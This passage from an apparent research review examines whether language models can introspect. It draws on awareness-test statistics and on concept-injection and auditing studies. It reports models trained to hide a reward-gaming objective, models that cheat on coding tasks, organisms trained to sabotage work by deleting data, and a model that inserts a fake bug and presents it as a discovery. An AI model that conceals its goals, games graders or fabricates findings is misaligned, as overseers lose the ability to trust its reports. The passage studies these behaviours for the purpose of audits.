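Subjective measures assume that people say they are guessing because the answer feels like a guess to them. A model's "I am guessing" may instead be a way of speaking it learned in training. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) reports that models tend not to express uncertainty, possibly because developers train them on human preferences, and people tend to prefer answers that sound sure.

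Suppose a model has learned to say "I am guessing" after every answer and gets 65% of them right. It would meet the guessing criterion, and because its stated confidence is constant, it would also meet the zero-correlation criterion. That confidence would not be evidence about its internal state, though a researcher might conclude that the model has knowledge it cannot recognise. Another model might learn to sound sure about geography and unsure about medicine because it usually gets geography questions right. Its confidence would match its accuracy even if it never used information about its own state.

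Steyvers and Peters note that the probabilities a model gives to possible answers usually distinguish right answers from wrong ones better than its stated confidence does. These probabilities come directly from the process that produces the answer, so they do not show that the model has separately judged how likely it is to be right, even though the gap looks like knowledge that the model has but does not report.

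Betting does not fully solve the problem. Dienes and Seth point out that simple machine-learning programs can learn to bet well without being conscious. Researchers could test whether a model's stated confidence depends on its internal state by changing the activations that carry its uncertainty while keeping the text of the question the same. If the model says "I am guessing" just as often after these changes, the phrase is probably a habit and not a report of its uncertainty.

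## What a missing report or a positive one can prove

When a person scores at chance on an awareness test, or a model denies an injection, there may have been nothing to report, or the test may have been too small or too noisy to detect what was there. A correct report raises a different doubt, because whatever created the state may also have produced the right words in a way that didn't depend on the state.

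### Small null results that add up

In a contextual cueing experiment, people search for a target, such as a letter T, among similar shapes. Some layouts repeat, and people learn to find the target faster in those. When researchers later ask which layouts are familiar, people usually do not score significantly better than chance. Many researchers concluded that the learning was unconscious.

*Underpowered Samples, False Negatives, and Unconscious Learning* (Vadillo, Konstantinidis and Shanks, 2016) collected 181 awareness tests from 73 such studies. About a fifth of the tests showed significant awareness, compared with the roughly one in twenty expected if nobody had been aware of anything. Across the tests reported in enough detail to combine, people scored an average of 0.31 standard deviations above chance (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.37). Selective publication could not explain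 the excess of positive results.

Most of the individual studies were too small to reliably detect an effect of this size. If the true effect is 0.31, a study of 16 people has about a 21% chance of a significant result, and a study would need about 84 people to raise that chance to 80%. Researchers running small studies could therefore repeatedly report "no awareness" in people who had some.

An average above chance does not show that awareness caused the faster searches. Colagiuri and Livesey (2016) tested large samples and found no reliable relationship between people's awareness scores and how much they had learned, which seems to favour unconscious learning. But noise in either measure also hides a relationship:

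observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of measure 1 × reliability of measure 2)

Vadillo and colleagues (2022) argue that measures of contextual cueing are so unreliable that a missing correlation is weak evidence either way. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. If two measures have reliabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, even a perfect relationship between the things they measure would appear as a correlation of only 0.24. One of the co-authors, Dienes, has long defended unconscious knowledge.

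### Why people who score at chance may still be aware

Some researchers select only the participants who scored at chance on the awareness test and show that they learned anyway. Shanks (2017), in *Regressive Research*, explains why this can mislead. A person's score combines what they know with luck, and a group chosen for low scores will include many people who were unlucky. Their true scores will tend to be closer to the average for everyone:

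expected true score = group mean + reliability × (observed score − group mean)

Suppose that people average 0.55 on a test where guessing gives 0.50, and that the test's reliability is 0.3. For participants selected because they scored exactly 0.50, the expected true score is:

0.55 + 0.3 × (0.50 − 0.55) = 0.535

On average, these people are still aware of something, and a second test would probably show it. With a reliability of 0.9, the expected true score would be 0.505, so the problem would almost disappear. The same doubt applies to the two seemingly unaware people among the 45 in Willingham, Greeley and Bardone's sequence experiment.

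Sklar, Goldstein and Hassin (2021) reply that regression to the mean does not explain away the evidence for unconscious processing. Their reply is compatible with the formula, which shows that the selected group probably retains some awareness, but not that this awareness is enough to produce their performance. Awareness that yields a score 3.5 points above chance might be too weak to account for a large improvement on the task.

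This problem is easier to manage with language models because researchers can repeat a test many more times. Researchers injected 500 concepts into Gemma 100 times each, and it never detected 63 of them. If its true detection rate for one of those concepts were 3%, the chance of it missing all 100 injections would be less than 5%. These misses are unlikely to be bad luck, but they apply to only one prompt and one injection strength.

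### What a convincing null result needs

*Unconscious Influences on Decision Making* (Newell and Shanks, 2014) sets four requirements for an awareness test. One is "reliability", which here means freedom from outside influences, not consistency of scores, its meaning in the formulas above.

| Requirement | What it demands |
|---|---|
| Reliability | Factors that do not affect performance, such as a wish to please the experimenter, should not affect the awareness test. |
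| Relevance | The test should ask about the information that actually guides performance. |
| Immediacy | The test should come during the task or as soon as possible afterwards. |
| Sensitivity | The test should give people the best conditions for retrieving what they know, including the cues they had during the task. |

They conclude that few claims of unconscious influence on decisions meet these requirements. In a published reply, Ogilvie and Carruthers (2014) agree that psychologists need better tests but argue that general scepticism about unconscious processes is unwarranted. Dienes prefers to measure people's confidence, but this also depends on null results, since a researcher may need to show that confidence is no higher when people are right than when they are wrong.

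An ordinary significance test cannot support such a claim, because a result that fails to reach significance may reflect either no effect or too little data. Dienes (2014) recommends the Bayes factor instead:

Bayes factor = probability of the data if people are aware / probability of the data if they are not

By convention, a value above 3 is reasonable evidence of awareness, and a value below 1/3 is reasonable evidence against it. Values in between are inconclusive.

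For example, a person might get 52 of 100 two-way choices right. If awareness would give a score of 65%, the Bayes factor is 0.03, which is strong evidence against awareness. If awareness would give a score of only 55%, the factor is 0.90, so the same data are almost no evidence either way. A fuller calculation averages over a range of plausible scores, but the researcher still has to justify that range. A conclusion of "no awareness" therefore always means no awareness of at least a certain size.

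The dispute continues, but it has shifted towards methods. *Studying Unconscious Processing: Contention and Consensus* (Stockart et al., 2025) offers shared recommendations for research but leaves some disagreements unresolved.

### An injected pain state

The most thorough null result for language models is in Ferrara's *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (November 2026). Ferrara used a direction that Tagliabue, Dung and Berg had found by comparing descriptions of pain with descriptions of fear, sadness and other states. A "pain state" here means activations with this direction added, and the experiment does not test whether a model feels anything. Pain has a familiar name, so a lack of vocabulary cannot explain a failure to report it.

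Ferrara tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B. Both Qwen models also ran with an adapter, a small set of extra weights, that Tagliabue and colleagues had trained to stop the model from denying feelings. The test had three steps:

1. Ferrara added the pain direction while the model read a neutral task and wrote its answer.
2. In a new turn, the model reported whether anything had changed and chose between pain, sadness, fear, a push with no emotional character, and nothing.
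3. The model answered the same question about the same transcript without the added direction, so it had only its own altered words to go on.

For further comparison, Ferrara ran some trials with no injection and others that injected random directions, rescaled to disrupt the model's output about as much as the pain direction did.

The two smaller models, including the 7B model with its adapter, were tested in 36 combinations of configuration, wording and injection strength, with 120 tasks in each. In 35 of these combinations, the model never named the injected pain. In the remaining one, Llama named pain in 4 trials, but it also named pain in 3 trials when it had only the text. Qwen2.5-32B did not name pain in any of 2,880 trials.

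Other measurements showed the state clearly:

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B deletes a user's photographs when it could turn on a desk lamp | 80–83% with the pain direction, 16–29% with sadness, 0% with no injection |
| A linear probe distinguishes pain from sadness just before the report | 98–100% accuracy, compared with 58–77% from the altered text alone |
| The model names the injected emotion after training on 80 other tasks | 100% of trials |
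| The model names it on the same transcripts without training | 0% of trials |

The behavioural evidence is less specific than it looks. The 32B model without its adapter deleted the photographs as often under sadness as under pain when the alternative was a switch connected to nothing. In a related task, the pain direction led it to delete a user's files in 67% of trials when the harmful button came first and 9% when it came second. The pain direction clearly affects choices, but part of the effect is a preference for the first option.

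The perfect scores after training are also weaker evidence than they seem. Ferrara trained Llama and Qwen2.5-7B to report six directions, then tested them on five others. When prompted with the wording used in training, Llama named none of the new directions correctly, and Qwen named at most 6% correctly. Qwen called sadness "pain" every time. The models seem to have learned names for particular directions rather than a general way to report their states, so training may have created a connection that the original models lacked.

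### How the null result holds up

The amount of data is a strength. If a model could use the injected state to name the emotion in 2.5% of trials, it would have less than a 5% chance of never doing so in 120:

(1 − 0.025)¹²⁰ ≈ 0.048

Combining the tests reveals no hidden success, although small effects could have added up across conditions, as they did for contextual cueing. Over 180 combinations that also include sadness and fear, only four of 21,600 paired trials had a correct report with the injected state and an incorrect one from the text alone. Regression to the mean is not a concern because Ferrara did not select models or trials for low scores.

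The Bayes factor from 120 failures depends on how often a model with the ability would succeed. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named injected concepts on about 20% of trials in Lindsey's test. A model that named pain that often would have less than one chance in 400 billion of never doing so in 120 independent trials. If it named pain only 1% of the time, the probability would be 0.30, so 120 failures are barely evidence against an ability that rare. The 2,880 trials with the 32B model count against even a 1% rate, although they reuse the same tasks and so provide less information than independent trials would.

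Newell and Shanks's reliability requirement raises the question of whether the models had simply learned to deny feelings. The adapter should reduce that tendency. With one wording, it made Qwen2.5-7B report a pattern with no emotional character in 90% to 96% of trials, whether or not there was an injection. When Ferrara removed the option of answering "nothing" in some tests, the smaller models still did not choose pain more often than they did from the text alone. Trained denial is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, though the adapter may not have removed all of it.

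Relevance is less certain. When Ferrara had Llama complete sentences ending in "I feel:", the pain direction produced words such as "guilty" and "stupid", but no words for physical pain. "Worthlessness" might describe the state better than "pain", in which case the main test did not offer the right answer. Another test let the smaller models describe their state freely, but they did no better. A model could also report that something had changed without naming it. In 8 of 120 trials at the highest strength with one wording, Llama did so with the injected state but reported no change from the text alone. The opposite never happened. Counting only correct names would miss this excess of 6.7 percentage points.

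In the main test, the added direction was no longer active while the model wrote its report. To meet the demand for immediacy, Ferrara also tested models with the direction active during both the question and the answer. At about the strength used in the original pain research, models named pain in at most 1.9% of reports. At a higher strength, Ferrara compared these reports with the same altered model's judgement of a neutral passage by someone else. Only Qwen2.5-7B with its adapter named pain more often in its own reports than when judging the passage, by 2.2 percentage points. Most reports at that strength had broken down into emotional prose that another model had to classify, and with so many comparisons, this small excess could easily be due to chance.

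The sensitivity requirement leaves the most doubt. The state could be decoded accurately, so the information was available, but this does not show that the untrained model could use it. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues made another Qwen model far more likely to report an injection by adding a document about introspection. None of the wordings in Ferrara's main tests included such an explanation, so a different prompt might have led the model to report more.

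The tests did detect some states, though. When the options included joy, calm, the ocean and music, injecting one of these sometimes raised the probability of its own label in Qwen2.5-7B more than that of any other label. Injecting pain or sadness never had a comparable specific effect. All these states have common names, so a ready label is not enough for a model to report a state. The null result is good evidence that these models do not readily report this state, but much weaker evidence that no model could report it under any prompt.

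### Causal bypassing

A correct report can mislead too. Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, describe how researchers usually test whether a report depends on a state: they change the state and see whether the report changes with it. The test assumes this chain of causes:

intervention → internal state → report

But the intervention may affect the report directly:

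intervention → report

A model's description of itself can be true without depending on the state it describes, which Morris and Plunkett call causal bypassing. Suppose a researcher trains a model to make risky choices, and it then describes itself as bold. The description is true, but training could have taught the choices and the description separately. Morris and Plunkett make the same point about people. Someone who has read a book on psychology may correctly guess that they judge risks by how easily examples come to mind, without noticing themselves doing it.

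The difference matters when the model's behaviour changes. A model that has only learned to say "I am risk-seeking" may go on saying it afterwards, whereas a report that depends on the current state would change too.

Morris and Plunkett originally thought that Lindsey's test avoided the problem for detection. Adding a vector for capital letters makes the model more likely to talk about capitals or shouting, so naming the concept correctly proves little. But they saw no reason why the vector would make the model report an injection unless the model had registered the change.

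A commenter on their post imagined a way around this. A playwright has bet that they can work the word "aardvark" naturally into a play. In one scene, a surgeon stimulates a patient's brain and asks whether the patient notices anything. The playwright has the patient answer "yes" so that the patient can then report seeing an aardvark. Similarly, an injected "ocean" vector might lead a model to say "yes" because this is a natural way to start talking about the ocean.

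Lindsey's follow-up, in which the model could talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, makes this explanation less likely. The discussion also produced a harder test, in which the researcher tells the model to expect one concept and injects another. If the model says "yes" only because that lets it mention the injected concept, it should tend to say "no" in this test. Morris and Plunkett added a note to their post accepting that even detection might involve causal bypassing.

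Ferrara's comparison with a neutral passage shows how easily a researcher could mistake such an effect for a report. With the pain direction active at the higher strength, Llama named pain in 37.8% of reports about itself, but it also found pain in 38.3% of neutral passages written by someone else. The direction seems to have affected everything the model wrote about emotion.

### Tampering with the model or with the text

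A report can depend on an internal state without coming from monitoring that state. Singh and colleagues set two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. One is privileged access, which means the report must depend on something in the model's internal state that the input alone would not reveal. They argue that experiments in which models learn to predict labels derived from their own activations fail this condition, because the labels can often be inferred from the text.

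The other condition is second-order computation. A model that judges whether a film review is positive uses its internal state, but nobody would call that introspection. To introspect, the model would need to represent something about that state, such as "my normal processing has changed". Singh and colleagues compare this with computer programs. Every program uses the values in its memory, but only some can get descriptions of those values and act on them.

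Concept injection meets the condition of privileged access because the text is the same with and without the injection. However, the usual design does not show what the model has detected. On every injection trial, someone has altered the model's activations and the model's state is also unusual in some way, so a "yes" could depend on either fact.

To separate them, Singh and colleagues added trials in which they left the activations unchanged but told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept and related everything to it. When the models could answer only "injection" or "nothing", Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B answered "injection" much more often on trials with a real injection than on ordinary trials. But they also often answered "injection" on trials with the misleading prompt.

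That mistake is partly understandable, because a prompt about an obsession changes a model's activations and the answer options did not include a cause in the text. Singh and colleagues therefore added a third option, that the text had been manipulated. Llama performed near chance and chose "injection" too often, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma-3-27B had largely reproduced Lindsey's result with two options, but it also failed with three.

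These results are good evidence that the models did not recognise injections as such. A general sensitivity to anything unusual would explain their answers. The results do not show that the models cannot introspect, as Singh and colleagues say. A person may notice an intrusive thought without knowing whether a conversation or a brain stimulator caused it, and a model might likewise detect its own state without being able to identify the cause.

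A general alarm would have an advantage in detecting a state without a name, because it would not need to recognise the state's content. But it might not go off for a state that was always present, because that state would not seem unusual.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues reply that they do not claim to have shown monitoring of internal states, which is the subject of Singh and colleagues' conclusion. They claim only that a model's answers can depend on an earlier injection and on which concept was injected. They have not tested whether the signal in their model's intermediate layers would distinguish an injection from a misleading prompt.

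Their other evidence against a purely general alarm is mixed. Across 24 combinations of wording and document, the prompts that made Qwen-32B better at detecting injections also tended to reveal more about which concept had been injected (correlation 0.68). This suggests that detection and identification share some information. In two larger models, the correlations were only 0.23 and 0.19, and neither was significant.

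Singh and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B almost never reported an injection. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also found weak detection in that model when the prompt gave only a plain description, with 55% accuracy against 50% for guessing. Adding any of the documents they tested raised accuracy to between 79% and 94%. The missing reports in the first experiment may therefore reflect the prompt more than a lack of information, though better detection does not show that the model was monitoring itself.

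### Re-tests across many models

A positive report should need more evidence if introspection was unlikely to begin with. The forum post *skepticism about introspection in llms* argues that training does little to encourage introspection. Models first learn to predict text that people wrote, which requires a good understanding of people but not of the models themselves. Later training rewards helpful answers and correct solutions, and a model can usually judge its progress by rereading what it has written.

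The post also warns against inferring a general ability from success with one kind of state. Each attention head extracts only some information from earlier positions, so a model might have learned to report one state without any means of reporting another. Ferrara's trained models are consistent with this, because they named the states used in training without error but almost none of the others. If untrained models are similar, success with "bread" would be little evidence that a model can report other kinds of state.

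*LLM Introspection* (Shiller, December 2026) re-examines a year of concept-injection research by running existing experiments on a wide range of models. It also looks at how models' denials of having mental states affect their answers. Shiller calls the current results "fairly messy" and concludes that much of what had looked like access to internal states can be explained without introspection.

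This weakens the case for introspection in open models, but the question remains open for the most capable models, which outsiders cannot test in the same way. Shiller argues that researchers with access to those models now have to show that the models differ from open ones.

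## Whether goals and deceptive intentions would go unreported

Most of the experiments so far put a state into a model, such as an injected "bread" vector, and asked the model to report it. The safety worry is about states that come from training, such as an unintended goal or a plan to mislead. The argument that a model might leave these out has three premises and a conclusion:

1. When a model reports an internal state, it draws mainly on the part of that state that is close to words.
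2. A goal or intention can steer the model's behaviour through other parts.
3. Ordinary questions do not bring the content of those other parts into a form close to words.
4. A model can therefore answer a question about its goals sincerely and still leave some of them out.

Here, an answer is sincere if the model is not holding back something it would otherwise say. The conclusion follows only if all three premises are true of the same goal. Each premise has some support, but the evidence comes from experiments on different internal states.

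### Reporting tendencies and quantities

In swap and injection tests on Claude models, the small J-space component of a concept vector affected answers far more than the larger remainder did. This supports the claim that models' reports depend on the part of their internal state close to words. But the tests asked for single words, and the best objection to the claim is that models can also report tendencies and quantities that no single word names.

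Betley and colleagues (2025) further trained (fine-tuned) models on narrow sets of examples to make risky choices or write insecure code. The examples did not describe these tendencies, but the models could later describe them, even with no examples in the prompt.

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested whether models could report something more precise. They invented 100 characters, each of whom made one kind of choice. Macbeth, for instance, always chose between two condos. Each character gave a random weight between −100 and 100 to five attributes, such as ceiling height, and chose the option with the higher score:

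score = sum over attributes of (weight × normalised value)

Suppose Macbeth considers only two attributes, giving ceiling height a weight of 80 and floor area a weight of −40. A condo with values of 0.9 for height and 0.2 for area scores 72 − 8 = 64. Another with 0.4 for height and 0.9 for area scores 32 − 36 = −4, so Macbeth chooses the first.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 5,000 such choices without ever showing them the weights. They estimated the weights each model had learned from its new choices, then asked in separate conversations how heavily it was weighting each attribute. The table shows how closely the reported weights correlated with the estimated ones:

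| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model guesses the fine-tuned model's weights | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Fine-tuned model reports its own weights | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, after training on accurate reports for other characters | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Model reports weights it already had, before and after that training | 0.46 → 0.71 | 0.40 → 0.70 |

The models could not have relied on common sense, because the weights were random, or on their earlier choices, which they could not see. Singh and colleagues call this the most carefully controlled positive result in the literature. A correlation of 0.54 still leaves about 70% of the variation in the weights unexplained.

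Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that the models may not have been introspecting. Fine-tuning on the choices might also have taught the models to give matching reports, which would be causal bypassing. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) adapts the design to investigate this possibility. It separates how well a model's choices match the intended weights from how well its reports match its choices, so the reports can count as faithful even if training instilled the intended preference poorly.

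These studies show that models can report more than single stored words. But the researchers did not separate the J-space component from the rest of the internal state, so the studies do not show which part the reports came from. The claim about reports therefore has good support for named concepts but is untested for dispositions.

### Goals that appear in the Jacobian lens

The evidence that behaviour can depend on other parts of a state comes mostly from routine tasks. For example, after the swap of "Spanish" for "French", Claude kept writing Spanish and could still notice a French sentence inserted into a Spanish passage. Deception usually takes more planning than these tasks, and complex reasoning got worse when researchers suppressed the J-space. A deceptive plan might therefore have to pass through directions that are close to words.

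Gurnee and colleagues found signs of this in two models that other researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. MacDiarmid and colleagues had given the first model documents about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it on real coding tasks with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. The model learned to cheat on many of the real tasks.

Gurnee and colleagues gave this model 40 ordinary coding requests, started its reply with "I", and applied the lens at that word. For a request to write a credit card number checker, the top words included "fake", "secretly", "fraud" and "trick". For a comparison model without this training, the top words included "code" and "request".

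Marks and colleagues (2025) had trained the second model to exploit supposed biases in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 words at the start of the model's replies, even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared in a comparison model. The logit lens, an older method, found neither word in the misaligned model.

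These readings are strong evidence against the idea that hidden goals generally lack words. However, both models had been trained on documents that described the misbehaviour in words. In the coding model, the deception words appeared after training on these documents, before reinforcement learning had taught it to cheat. The lens may therefore have picked up the subject of the documents as well as an intention. Gurnee and colleagues also caution that a misaligned behaviour might bypass the J-space if it is practised enough.

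A training experiment gives further evidence that representations tied to words can influence behaviour, though other representations may influence it too. The researchers interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 partway through tasks with questions such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" They trained it only on answers to these questions, and the answers drew on Anthropic's written principles. Its behaviour on the tasks then improved even when nobody interrupted it. Words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the lens, and removing the vectors for these words largely reversed the improvement.

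### Factors that models do not mention

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, looked for omissions that nobody had deliberately trained into a model. They tested seven models on hiring, loan and university admission decisions in four steps:

1. Another model reads a few applications and suggests factors that might influence decisions, without seeing any decisions.
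2. For each factor, it writes two versions of the same application, one with the factor and one without it.
3. The tested model gives its reasoning and a decision for each version.
4. When the two decisions differ, a grader checks whether the reasoning cites the factor.

The researchers call a factor an unverbalized bias if it significantly favours one decision and the model cites it in at most 30% of the pairs where the decision changes. Saying that religion was "not a factor" counts as citing it, but merely repeating the application's mention of religion does not.

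Across 2,500 pairs of loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when a sentence linked the applicant to a minority religion. The model cited religion in only 12.4% of the pairs where its decision changed. In one pair, it treated the applicant's debt as an insurmountable problem in one version but said in the other that good credit outweighed the same debt.

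In the hiring task, the unmentioned effects ranged from 2.7 to 5.1 points, and those involving gender or race favoured women and Black applicants. QwQ-32B also favoured Spanish speakers by 4.0 points. These effects are small, and about a third of the biases found across the study had 95% confidence intervals that included zero. In 83% of the combinations of factor and model where the researchers reported no hidden bias, the model had cited the factor too often for a bias to count as hidden.

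*Value Leakage* (2026) found a similar omission in a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8. When choosing between activities, the model favoured the ones it preferred. Its full reasoning sometimes mentioned that it could not choose truly at random, but never mentioned this bias.

These studies are good evidence that models leave out influences on their decisions, but they do not show that the influences were hard to put into words, since religion and gender have common names. Arcuschin and colleagues examined what models mentioned without being asked, not whether they could answer a direct question about religion. An effect of 3.7 points may also be hard to notice within a single decision, because most decisions would be the same without it.

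### Whether a question would bring a goal into words

A direct question might be enough to make a model report such an influence. The lens showed "adjective" or the length of a line only after researchers asked Claude about it, which counts against the claim that questions do not move such information. But those questions specified what kind of answer to give, and Plunkett and colleagues listed every attribute, whereas a question like "What are you trying to do?" provides much less guidance.

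A model's answers to questions about its broad traits can track its behavior. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers or insecure code. Such training can make a model harmful in unrelated conversations, an effect called emergent misalignment. They then retrained the models on correct answers or secure code. At each stage, they asked the model whether it was good or evil, harmless or harmful, and so on. Across 15 versions, self-rated and actual harmfulness correlated at 0.79.

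For the trivia models, the average scores on a scale from 0 to 1 were:

| Stage | Harmful answers | Harmful intentions chosen | Self-rated harmfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on wrong answers | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| After retraining on correct answers | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.14 |

The self-ratings fell by more than three quarters, but harmful answers fell by only about 40%. The first column counts only the worst of ten answers to each provocative prompt, so a score of 0.43 there is not equivalent to a self-rating of 0.43. Even so, a safety test that relied on self-ratings would have overstated the improvement, especially in the two smaller models. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) also distinguishes "coherent-persona" models, whose self-descriptions fit their harmful behaviour, from "inverted-persona" models, whose self-descriptions do not.

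How a model learned a behaviour may also affect whether it can describe that behaviour. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country. Some models learned from conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, and others from documents that described it. The models often admitted the behaviour when asked, until the researchers trained them not to. After that training, the models that had learned from documents admitted it more often than those that had learned from conversations.

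This fits the idea that models report a disposition more readily if they already have words for it. But the documents described a fictional model called PRISM-4, and the researchers told the tested models that they were PRISM-4. A model that admitted to a disposition might therefore have been repeating what it had read about PRISM-4, without having any access to its own disposition.

### Momentary intentions and standing dispositions

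A momentary intention exists as a pattern of activations while the model acts on it, so researchers can look for it there. In one session, Claude Opus 4.6 searched some software for a bug, failed to find one, and decided to insert a fake bug and present it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" at the comma where the model changed course and "fake" at the word "add", before the model had written any word related to deception.

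A standing disposition is a tendency that training has built into a model's weights, the fixed numbers that determine how it processes text. It may produce no distinctive activations until something triggers it. When the model that cheated on coding tasks received requests unrelated to coding, the lens showed no deception words. If researchers asked this model about its goals in an ordinary conversation, it might have no active intention to report. Anthropic has similarly trained three models to sabotage the company's work during internal use, for example by deleting data, but generally not elsewhere.

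Other dispositions may always be active. Gurnee and colleagues studied a model that had learned to please reward models, and "reward" and "bias" appeared in the lens on every kind of prompt they tried. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) examined models that can describe a behaviour learned in fine-tuning without being trained to do so, and found that a single vector could reproduce the full behavioural effect. Such a disposition might therefore act as a steady push in one direction.

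A model could describe a dormant disposition even with no current state to read, because training might have taught it a true sentence about itself. It might also imagine the situation and work out what it would do. Binder and colleagues (2024) found that models could learn to predict their own answers better than other models could predict them, but Singh and colleagues explain that such a model may compute its answer internally and then describe it. Plunkett and colleagues encouraged something similar by asking models to imagine making a choice. Imagining a situation can reveal a dormant disposition only if the question recreates what triggers it, which is difficult if nobody knows the trigger.

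### Unable, unasked or unwilling

A model that leaves out a goal may be unable to report it, or the question may not call for it. In either case its answer could be sincere. It may also be unwilling, which in a model means that training has taught it to withhold an answer it could give. Different evidence points to each explanation:

| Explanation | Evidence that points to it |
|---|---|
| Unable | The goal continues to affect behaviour, but specific questions, changed incentives and openings written for the model all fail to produce a correct report. |
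| Unasked | A more specific question produces a correct report without further training, and a model that lacks the goal answers differently. |
| Unwilling | The report appears when researchers remove the pressure to conceal or write the start of the reply, while the goal stays the same. |

The comparison with a model that lacks the goal matters because a leading question can suggest its own answer. When researchers ask whether a model adds chocolate to please a reward model, a "yes" is little evidence of that goal if an ordinary model gives the same answer.

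The model trained by Marks and colleagues is the clearest example of unwillingness to report a goal. They gave it documents describing 52 biases that reward models supposedly had, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate, then trained it to exploit these biases and hide that it was doing so. In a blind audit, three of four human teams discovered this hidden objective. Two of the techniques tested on the model avoided questioning it as an assistant. It revealed information about the biases in 1.2% of samples when it wrote the user's next message, and in 11.4% when it completed a third-person description of the assistant.

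*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) repeated the training with an open Llama model. In one exchange, the model wrote a probability both as 3.5% and as odds of 1:28, and the user asked why. Before the training in concealment, the model attributed this to a bias in the reward models used to train it. Afterwards, it said the odds format was "simply a way of expressing probabilities that I find helpful". Automated attempts to make it admit the objective often succeeded before this training but almost never afterwards. The model exploited the biases as often as before, so its silence did not mean the goal had gone.

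Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, provide evidence that training in concealment taught the model to withhold its goal rather than breaking its ability to report it. They trained a small set of extra weights on hundreds of models with known behaviours, so that each model would describe its own behaviour when asked. They then added these weights to the replicated model, which was not among those hundreds. Across 100 general questions, it reported 16 of the 52 biases, compared with two without the extra weights. Adding a single trained vector to another model more than doubled its rate of correct self-descriptions, so much of the information seems to have been present already.

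Even with the extra weights, the replicated model never reported that its overall aim was to get high scores from reward models. This is only weak evidence that it couldn't report this aim, because Shenoy and colleagues had trained the weights to make models report single behaviours. The model had also talked about reward models before it learned to conceal its objective. The extra weights also made models report behaviours they didn't have, so researchers can't accept every admission as true.

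Several other experiments point to unwillingness:

- *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes a model that replied as though it knew the user was female but denied knowing this when asked. The most effective way to reveal such secrets was to write the start of the model's reply and let it continue.
- *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes work by Li and colleagues in which training models to admit simple factual mistakes also led them to admit hidden objectives.
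- *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found that removing the direction linked to refusals raised Gemma's detection of injected concepts from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%.

Inability is harder to establish, because an untried question or prompt might succeed. Researchers also need to find the goal without relying on the model's report. *Diff Mining* (2026) does this by comparing a model's scores for possible next words before and after fine-tuning. On the model with 52 hidden biases, it recovered words that match individual biases, such as "chocolate" and "Kotlin" (a programming language), as well as "AI", which points to their common theme.

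### Asking a model what it is trying to do

A model that has learned to do whatever its grader scores highly might add chocolate to a banana bread recipe, then tell a researcher who asks about its aim that it is trying to help the user. The replicated model did something similar. When asked about its hidden goal, it said that it had no hidden agenda, but it also mentioned that July has "31.0 days". It had learned to add unnecessary decimal places because reward models supposedly gave them higher scores.

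The general answer may be true but incomplete if the researcher has not asked the right question. The model may treat pleasing the grader as part of being helpful, just as a cook might say "I'm making dinner" without mentioning that a restaurant critic is coming. The researcher could ask which features make the model prefer one recipe to another. If its answer includes chocolate and the fact that graders reward it, while an ordinary model's answer does not, the first question was too broad.

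If the model is unwilling to explain, more specific questions may only produce more denials. The researcher could begin the model's reply with "I added chocolate because" or train it to admit unrelated mistakes, then ask again. A true explanation would suggest that the model had been withholding it, unless an ordinary model given the same opening produced the same explanation.

If the model cannot report the goal, it may keep reporting that it is being helpful under all these conditions. It might even report a preference for adding chocolate, which it can infer from its recipes, without connecting that preference to the grader. To test this, researchers could strengthen and weaken the direction that drives the habit. If the recipes changed but the explanation did not, the explanation would not depend on what was guiding the model's choices.

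Researchers have audited some language models for the goal of pleasing reward models. These models are a poor test of whether a model could be unable to report its goal, because their training documents gave them words for it. A better test would use a model that had learned its grader's preferences from scores alone, with no text describing them.

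## Ways of reporting that do not need an existing word

A model that learned its grader's preferences from scores alone might have no words for them. Researchers could teach it a new word, give it a label through examples, ask it for a number, or train another model to translate its activations into English. Each method produces readable answers, but none has yet shown that a model can report a state that ordinary language does not cover.

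### Teaching a model a new word

In their position paper on vocabulary, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim proposed inventing words for concepts that people and machines do not yet share. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small open model, in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. They added a token to the model's vocabulary and trained only that token's embedding, the vector the model starts from when it reads the token.

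The procedure has four steps:

1. A stronger model writes answers that show a concept, such as answering in a single sentence.
2. The researchers add "Give me a ~word answer" to each question, where "~word" stands for the new token. They adjust its embedding until Gemma prefers the answers that show the concept to its usual ones.
3. They ask Gemma what the new word means. Gemma has never seen a description of it.
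4. They replace the new word in the prompt with Gemma's description and check whether the answers change in the same way. They call this plug-in evaluation.

The score compares the change with the one in the training answers:

share of gap closed = (new score − usual score) / (training score − usual score)

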